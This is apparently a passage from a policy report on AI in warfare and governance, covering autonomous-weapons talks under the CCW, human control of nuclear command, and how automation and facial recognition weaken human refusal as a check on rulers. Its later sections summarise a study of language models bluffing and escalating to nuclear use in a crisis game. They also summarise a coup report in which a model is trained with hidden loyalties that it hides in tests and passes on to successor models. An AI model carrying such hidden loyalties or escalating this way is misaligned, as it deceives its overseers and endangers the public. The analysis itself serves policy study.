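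| Definition | Is the radar-hunting munition an autonomous weapon? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Yes | It chooses among all radars of a type |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | No, if somebody can stop it | A weapon needs all five characteristics |
| Russia | Probably not | The definition excludes ordnance |
| UN experts, 2026 | Yes | It can choose targets within a class |

### What the experts' report kept and lost

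The UN experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by formally objecting. In 2023 the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate and traces the support for going beyond it. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later 76 states wanted to negotiate, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority but not the consensus required.

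The experts met for 30 days over three years. On the last evening their chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is dated 4 September, although delegates finished early the next morning.

The report affirms that weapons need human judgement and control to comply with the law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The organization reports that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. It also reports that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, whereas it once covered all international law.

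Commanders need a weapon to be predictable and reliable so they can judge its effects before launch, and investigators need it to be traceable so they can establish who was responsible. Dropping the rest of international law removes human rights law, which sets the stricter limits on police use of force. Dropping ethics weakens the argument that a machine should not decide to kill a person even when the strike is lawful.

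Part of the lost content remains in different wording. According to a UN transcript, the chair told a meeting later in September that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which covers much of what predictability means. Some of the words had been missing for months. Before the first formal session of 2026, participants asked for predictability, traceability and reliability to go back into the text, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

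The Pentagon already accepts most of these ideas. Its directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can explain and audit, and for AI that is reliable and traceable. If American diplomats wanted these words removed, they were probably less worried about meeting the standards than about being obligated to other countries to meet them.

The states that agreed on the report still disagreed about its meaning. Turkey put on record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, and that control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument.

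### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which could decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted 25 days and a draft within a year.

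*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened over the course of a week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported the proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. On Friday the goal became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night it changed again, to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

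At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, as JURIST reported.

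Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts are now to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But Løvold is right that Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result in 2028, and the text no longer commits anyone to any prohibition.

A veto over new protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can be useful to the United States and Russia even though each party chooses which protocols to accept. If either country stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, allies, courts and investors could still judge its weapons by that protocol's standard. A government that expects to fall short of the standard therefore has a reason to stop others from adopting it.

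### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. At the Review Conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms. It already promotes a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

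There are serious arguments for this position. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind an army whatever weapon it uses, so a strike that breaks them is unlawful even without a treaty on autonomy. A definition that diplomats agree on in 2028 may not fit the weapons of 2035. Outsiders can't easily check what software a munition runs, so a government that kept to a treaty might face an enemy that had broken it. American officials have also said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

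The governments that want a treaty reply that states wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria warned in September that, without common rules, countries would follow a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and the four definitions suggest that they already do. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots complained that the November decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

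Existing law is more useful for judging a strike afterwards than for guiding a weapon's design. It forbids excessive civilian harm but doesn't specify whether a munition may search a town for six hours or whether someone must be able to recall it. Governments can accept every rule of international humanitarian law and still disagree about both questions, as Germany, France and Ireland showed when they discussed the timing of control. A treaty could settle such questions in advance.

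One version of the draft that the conference discussed would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". The United States is closer to the treaty's supporters on content than the votes suggest, since its directive requires limits on time and area, trained operators and understandable controls. Much of the dispute is about whether other governments may hold the United States to these requirements.

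### What landmines and cluster munitions suggest

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done so twice before. After the CCW's limits on landmines fell short, Canada invited willing governments to write the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them signed it that December. After a CCW review conference refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway began a similar process, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty.

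The mine ban still achieved a good deal. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty was not the only cause of these changes, because clearance programmes grew and some wars ended in the same years. The United States had also begun to show restraint before the treaty, halting its mine exports in 1992.

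The cluster munitions treaty offers clearer evidence that a ban can influence a country outside it. The United States had not joined the treaty, but in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions and blamed a political climate in which it struggled to get approval for foreign sales.

Neither ban held up well once a major war began in Europe. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because they feared Russia, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations. Recorded casualties rose again to about 6,300 in 2024.

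Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than anti-personnel mines. By 1997 many generals considered mines dispensable, whereas the Pentagon is now creating a command for autonomous warfare. A drone's software is also much harder to check than a stock of mines, which inspectors can count and watch engineers blow up. The countries that left the mine ban are also those most exposed to Russian drones, and they would probably soon leave a treaty that forbade them to respond with similar weapons.

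A treaty without the major powers would do little to restrain a war like the one in Ukraine, but it could do more in other areas. A ban on assisting with prohibited weapons could stop companies in member states from supplying sensors, processors and airframes for them. Member states could keep the weapons away from their own police. They could also refuse to host an ally's prohibited weapons, which would create problems for American forces that depend on bases abroad.

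A narrow ban would be more likely to survive than a broad one. States that fear invasion might give up autonomous weapons that target people while keeping those that intercept missiles or attack tanks. Such a ban would address the ICRC's main concern and leave frontline armies most of what they want for defence, though Ukraine and its neighbours might still want autonomous weapons that can stop infantry.

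A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would not end the talks in the CCW, but it could limit what they produce. In 2011, three years after the ban on cluster munitions, the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited only the older types. More than 50 countries, many of them parties to the ban, rejected it because they feared it would make the newer types acceptable again. The protocol would have bound some of the largest holders of cluster munitions, and without it they faced no specific limits on these weapons.

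## Human control over nuclear weapons

Russia and the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but both say that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements from China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and none from Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states.

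Agreement on human control is easier for nuclear weapons because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody can call back a ballistic missile. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so developers also have no data from a real attack to train or test warning systems on. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that software that performs well in simulations may still struggle in actual operations.

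There is also very little time to correct an error. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Once officers have detected and assessed a launch, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land.

### Four places where AI could enter

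AI could take part in a nuclear decision at several points:

- in early warning, by judging from satellite and radar data whether missiles are on their way;
- in advice to leaders, by summarising the crisis, predicting the enemy's next move and drafting options;
- in targeting, by choosing what each option would destroy and estimating how many people would die;
- in the release of weapons, by transmitting or carrying out the launch order.

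A rule that a person must give the launch order does not protect the information and options that person relies on. Suppose warning software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, and a second program drafts three options, all for immediate retaliation. The president picks the smallest. A human has made the decision, but based on a false report and a list that did not include waiting. War on the Rocks points out that errors can spread undetected through a command system whether or not a human stays in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias.

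An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that experts, including former military officials, fear false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch. Poisoned training data might instead cause a warning system to ignore a particular threat.

AI may still have a place in nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning, in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and in nuclear surety, which means keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. Predicting when a cooling pump will fail, for example, does not shorten the time anyone has to decide on a launch.

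### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the system's command centre south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very tense because less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

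Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he told them the alarm was false. He then had to wait for confirmation, because ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon. They detected none. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

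Petrov knew things that the computer, which had only the satellites' readings, did not take into account. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also knew that the system was new and that the military had rushed it into service. Still, he later put his chances of being right at about 50 percent.

Some invented numbers show why waiting for the radars made sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000, and the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Real attacks are even rarer here than in the Patriot example, so an alarm would be real only about 1 percent of the time. Now add a radar system that is equally reliable and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million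 days, so an attack reported by both would be real about 91 percent of the time.

The improvement depends on the two systems being independent. If an AI program merges their data into a single assessment, the officer may not be able to tell whether the radars confirmed the attack or the satellites alone produced the warning. A crisis makes the judgement harder, because if the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000, a satellite alarm alone has a 50% chance of being real.

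Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that no government would have launched on the basis of a single source and that several systems had to confirm an attack. If so, Petrov was one safeguard among several. But if he had reported an attack, he would still have used up minutes that his superiors needed to check the report.

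A rule limited to AI might not have covered Oko. RSIS uses "AI" for systems trained on large datasets rather than ones that follow pre-programmed rules. A modern classifier might well recognise sunlight on clouds, but it would have no data from a real attack to train on.

### Perimeter, the semi-automatic deterrent

The Soviet Union brought a system called Perimeter into service in January 1985 to ensure it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers and designers described how it worked. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radioactivity, ground tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and communication links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets, which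 would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Soviet planners had also considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", but by these accounts the leadership rejected it. Some descriptions of Perimeter leave out the crew and present it as able to launch by itself. Russia has not published the design, though the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

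Even with the crew, human control over Perimeter would be weak. The officers would have the authority to refuse to launch, but they would be cut off from their superiors and have little beyond the sensor readings for judging what had happened.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that their country could still retaliate if the warning proved true. His argument is serious because it addresses the time pressure that makes false alarms dangerous. But missile submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, can also let leaders wait, without giving sensors a role in the decision to retaliate. British prime ministers handwrite letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

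*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that wants its threats to be believed could therefore have a reason to give up some control, or at least to let its enemies think it has.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran a tournament to study how language models reason in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

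On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They made these choices at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the simulation created an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one. It told only the model whose action had been replaced, so the opponent had to judge whether the escalation was deliberate.

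The models bluffed, and their threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Payne found that the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance of human leaders to use these weapons, did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use. All-out strategic attacks were rare but occurred. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

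Deadlines greatly changed the results. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A defence ministry that tested an advisory model only in slow, open-ended exercises might miss such a change.

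The tournament's results cannot be used to predict what a government would do. It had no human players for comparison, and a model playing a leader alone is very different from a president who is surrounded by generals, diplomats and allies and whose family might die in the war. The game also rewarded winning, and the instructions gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader. Some of the win rates come from only 4 to 8 games, so a few different results would change them a lot, and a newer version of any of the models might play differently. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The results are better evidence about the advice a model might give, and they are a good reason to test that advice under pressure before relying on it.

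### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in what they cover and in their legal force.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge in a joint paper |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political understanding |
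| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Statute, but worded as a policy that AI "should not compromise" |
| China's arms-control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Statement of national policy |
| Russia's report to the 2026 review of the Nonproliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" | Statement about its own practice |
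| US Senate committee text, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be a binding ban, but was not law in early December |

The 2022 pledge is the broadest of the Western commitments because "informing" a decision includes early warning and advice. The Trump administration kept this element in its May 2026 report, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. But neither text specifies what the human has to do, so an analyst who reads an AI-generated warning aloud to the president counts as involved even if she cannot check it.

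The Biden–Xi understanding is narrower. Under it, software could detect an attack, draft the response options and choose the targets, as long as a person made the final decision. The understanding is important because it includes China, which had not joined the Western pledge.

The Senate committee's text is the only one in the table that would create a legal ban. It would bar using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. Liang reports that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would ban that use.

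The risks seem to justify tight restrictions on AI that selects nuclear targets, with room for tools that only check people's choices. One argument for leaving targeting out of the ban is that planners prepare most nuclear options long before a crisis, so they have time to check the software's work. A ban might also stop them from using it to find mistakes. But the school in Minab shows how an old record can stay in a target file for years, and in a crisis officers might have to revise their plans within hours. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers could also make the country that owns them afraid of losing them and therefore quicker to fire. Even a complete ban on AI in targeting would allow AI in early warning and advice.

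### From separate pledges to an agreement

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to turn the separate pledges into a common standard. Its non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies for putting this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI in these systems, according to RSIS, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

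Those discussions have barely begun. On 11 November 2026, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were discussing an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. Their presidents met in Shenzhen eight days later. Their joint statement, which appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that the statement also set out no steps for managing those risks. According to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference in early December and asked the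 nuclear powers, none of which attended, to keep their weapons under human control.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls for governments to define how much control people need rather than rely on the phrase "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers, followed by technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning these plans would give leaders more time, whatever software they used. The arithmetic of false alarms also suggests that warnings from satellites and radars should reach decision-makers separately before any program combines them.

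*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreement may be easier on AI than on other nuclear issues, and that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement reached now to remain useful for years. Verification would be very difficult, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore puts more weight on limits that states impose on themselves. Such limits have a better chance with nuclear weapons than with drones, because a government that guards against a false nuclear alarm also protects its own population from retaliation for a mistaken launch. An army that keeps a person in control of its drones may lose battles to one that doesn't.

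## Human participation as a check on rulers

Governments guard against a mistaken nuclear launch because they would suffer the consequences themselves, but they have no such reason to guard against their own repression. A ruler who orders the police to arrest the opposition or fire on a crowd usually does so deliberately. Rulers need other people to carry out such orders, and this has often limited their use.

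*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the army, the police and the civil service, whose members may refuse. Workers elsewhere can also make a coup less profitable by resisting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument about established dictators. Their supporters can abandon or overthrow them today, but that would no longer be true if AI systems that follow the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state.

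### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched along the ring road of Leipzig, in communist East Germany. Eight thousand members of the security forces faced them, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* recounts that the city's police chief suggested a retreat because of the crowd's size. Erich Honecker, the ruling party's leader in Berlin, could not be reached by phone, so the party's acting secretary in Leipzig revoked the order to break up the march. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

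Two local officials in this account used the discretion that an unanswered phone call had left them, but nobody mutinied. Software with a standing order to disperse illegal marches could have acted without an answer from Honecker.

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. By his account in the Los Angeles Times article *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No*, about 20 commanders of Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the building. Their superiors bullied them one by one and threatened them with court martial and execution, then tried again with all of them together in a gym. Yeltsin said the plotters postponed the attack four times, from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m. By morning the coup was collapsing.

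Other accounts of the coup are less heroic. *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) reports that Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, claimed that he and all his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin, although they risked a military tribunal if the coup succeeded. But commanders had an obvious interest in claiming afterwards that they had refused orders. Grachev had also attended planning sessions for the coup, and he later testified that he had doubted the plan to storm the parliament but kept his opinion to himself. Few troops changed sides, and the defence minister called off the operation after hearing how many people surrounded the building.

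Even the less heroic account partly supports the argument that people can check a ruler by refusing orders. The generals sent tanks into Moscow when the plotters told them to, but were unwilling to use them against the crowd. A crowd deters an attack partly because soldiers would have to shoot people and live with having done it. Using machines instead of soldiers would remove that part of the deterrent, though a ruler might still fear how foreign governments or the rest of the population would react.

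Refusal can also fail, and one person's refusal rarely stops a ruler who can find a replacement. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The authorities replaced him, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in under other officers, and in early June soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

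### How many refusals it takes

To see when refusals matter, suppose a ruler has 20 units and needs any 15 of them to crush a protest, so he fails if more than five refuse. Each human unit refuses with probability p, independently of the others, and automated units never refuse.

| Automated units out of 20 | Chance that the ruler succeeds if p = 30% | Chance that the ruler succeeds if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
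| 0 | 42% | 2% |
| 5 | 72% | 15% |
| 10 | 95% | 62% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

If p were only 5 percent, the ruler would almost certainly succeed without any machines, which is roughly what happened in Beijing. If p is high, automating half the units raises his chance of success from 2 to 62 percent. The check on his power can therefore disappear long before AI can replace every soldier. Real units don't decide independently, because officers watch one another. A few early refusals can set off many more, and a few early shootings can discourage them.

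Research on past uprisings suggests that refusals by security forces affect the outcome. Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent, and the nonviolent ones were more likely to win over members of the security forces. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that a nonviolent campaign's chances increase substantially when security forces defect. They count soldiers as defecting if they desert or if they stand by instead of following orders to repress.

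The causes of defection by security forces are harder to establish. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause defections as "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a government they expect to fall.

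Rulers try to organise their forces in ways that prevent defections. A study summarised by Peace Science Digest found that the likelihood of defection drops from 76 to 14 percent when an average country divides its security forces into a moderate number of specialised bodies instead of very few. Yet Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defections under rulers who had used a broad set of measures against coups. Both findings may hold, because dividing the forces is only one such measure, and others, such as promoting loyalists over better officers, can cause resentment. Automation would let rulers secure loyalty without that resentment.

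### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. All three depend on AI that could replace most soldiers, officials and AI researchers, and that is far more capable than the systems used for targeting in Gaza or Iran.

In the first case, a head of state openly builds a military and a civil service out of AI systems that obey him. This may look like ordinary modernisation, because armies want weapons that follow the chain of command and the head of state is at the top of it. But when he orders the systems to close the parliament, he doesn't need the agreement of anyone with the power to stop him.

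The second route uses hidden loyalties. Someone at an AI company, or an intruder, trains a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. Different agencies adopt the model, and it waits until it controls enough weapons or infrastructure to act. If the company also uses the model to develop its successors, the model can pass the loyalty on to them. The head of state need not be involved and could be the victim.

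The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials control a system much better than anything others have at planning, persuading, hacking or designing weapons. They can run many copies of it, which gives them the equivalent of a large expert staff without any colleagues who might object or talk to a journalist.

The paper proposes a different defence for each route. For the first, it recommends AI systems that refuse to take part in coups and rules against using AI for them. To detect hidden loyalties, it proposes outside audits of models and of how companies train them, along with better security against tampering. To prevent exclusive access, it recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. It also advises armies to buy AI from more than one developer.

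Rulers who automate may still depend on other people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) builds on the observation that rulers both need their armies and fear them. AI increases the state's capacity, but it also makes the ruler dependent on the AI agents and the companies that provide them. Engineers still have to run the data centres, replace broken machines and update the software. A strike by these engineers could be as damaging as a mutiny, but the ruler would have far fewer engineers than soldiers to bribe, threaten or replace.

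### Facial recognition and protest in China

Surveillance can weaken the same check much earlier. The officials in Leipzig backed down because 70,000 people had come. If software had helped the police find and intimidate the first few hundred protesters, the officials might never have faced that choice.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government purchasing contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from firms that make facial recognition software.

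They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, the security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. Local prosperity or a change of policy might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather predicted. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, for example, and storms do not otherwise make police departments buy software. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

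To find out whether the software reduces unrest, the economists could not simply compare places with and without it, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether weather that favours protest has less effect where the police already have more of it. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(W × A) + other factors

A is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and W is the unrest predicted from the weather. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. In the basic version, b₂ is 0.92 and b₃ is −0.23. One extra unit of W therefore adds 0.92 units of unrest where A is average, but 0.69 units, or 25% less, where A is one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half for a combined measure of facial recognition and cameras, but cameras alone did not have this effect.

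Beraja and colleagues tested other explanations. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't reflect a general enthusiasm for technology. Earlier unrest did not explain it either. But the estimate is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Although the weather is random, the amount of software each police force owns is not, and a force that buys a lot of it may also have become more repressive in ways missing from the data. The economists do not believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

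They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs. A department that replaces patrol officers with cameras and analysts has fewer people who meet protesters face to face. These findings fit the refusal argument, although hiring figures cannot show whether the remaining officers became more obedient.

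Repression also helped the industry. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, firms had released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49 percent, and some of these were for ordinary businesses. The firms also became more likely to export.

### Who used it in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. A university in Tehran had installed facial recognition at its gate. A mobile app called Nazer still depended on people willing to inform on strangers. Police and approved members of the public could use it to report the number plate of a car carrying an uncovered woman, and the owner then received a warning by text message.

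OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a software proposal. The software would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI banned the account but had no evidence of whether anyone built the system.

An elected government can use the same tools. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed the police to identify participants by facial recognition and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. On 28 June more than 100,000 people marched anyway, by the organisers' estimate, and in July the police said they would not punish people for attending. The software could have identified thousands of marchers, but officials had to decide whether to fine them.

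In the United States, immigration officers photograph people with an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares their faces with government databases. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, said in 2025 that officials had described a match as "definitive", so that an officer could disregard even a birth certificate showing American citizenship. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for one detained woman. An officer was involved both times. The public learned of the errors because a court could question an official about them.

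London's Metropolitan Police has far better accuracy figures. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts. Officers decide whether to stop someone after an alert. These results are good evidence that the software rarely misidentifies people, but they don't show whether everyone on the watch list belongs there. The software would be just as accurate at finding the organisers of lawful protests if a future government added them to the list.

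### Two people for every match

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human control over remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, such as at a passport gate.

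A second reviewer can catch many errors if she works independently. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 16 percent, compared with 40 percent for one reviewer alone. If the second trusts the first's judgment, they still miss 40 percent. The Act's explanatory text allows both reviewers to work for the same body and allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

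The rule has wide exceptions. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the areas where a wrong match can do the most harm. The Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore try to avoid the rule by classifying a surveillance programme as national security, though a court might reject the label.

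The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate part of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

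### An official in the loop who serves the ruler

One objection to relying on human control to check rulers is that a loyal official may approve whatever the ruler wants. Suppose an interior minister wants to arrest the organisers of a lawful march, and software has correctly identified 200 of them. Two officers compare the photographs, agree that every match is right and sign. They have followed the two-person rule, but it was designed to catch mistaken identities, so it does not prevent the arrest of people who were correctly identified.

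A military approval step is based on the assumption that the reviewer and the commander both want to hit the right target, so the reviewer mainly needs time and information. In the minister's case, the reviewer also needs a reason to oppose her own superior and a way to do so without being ruined.

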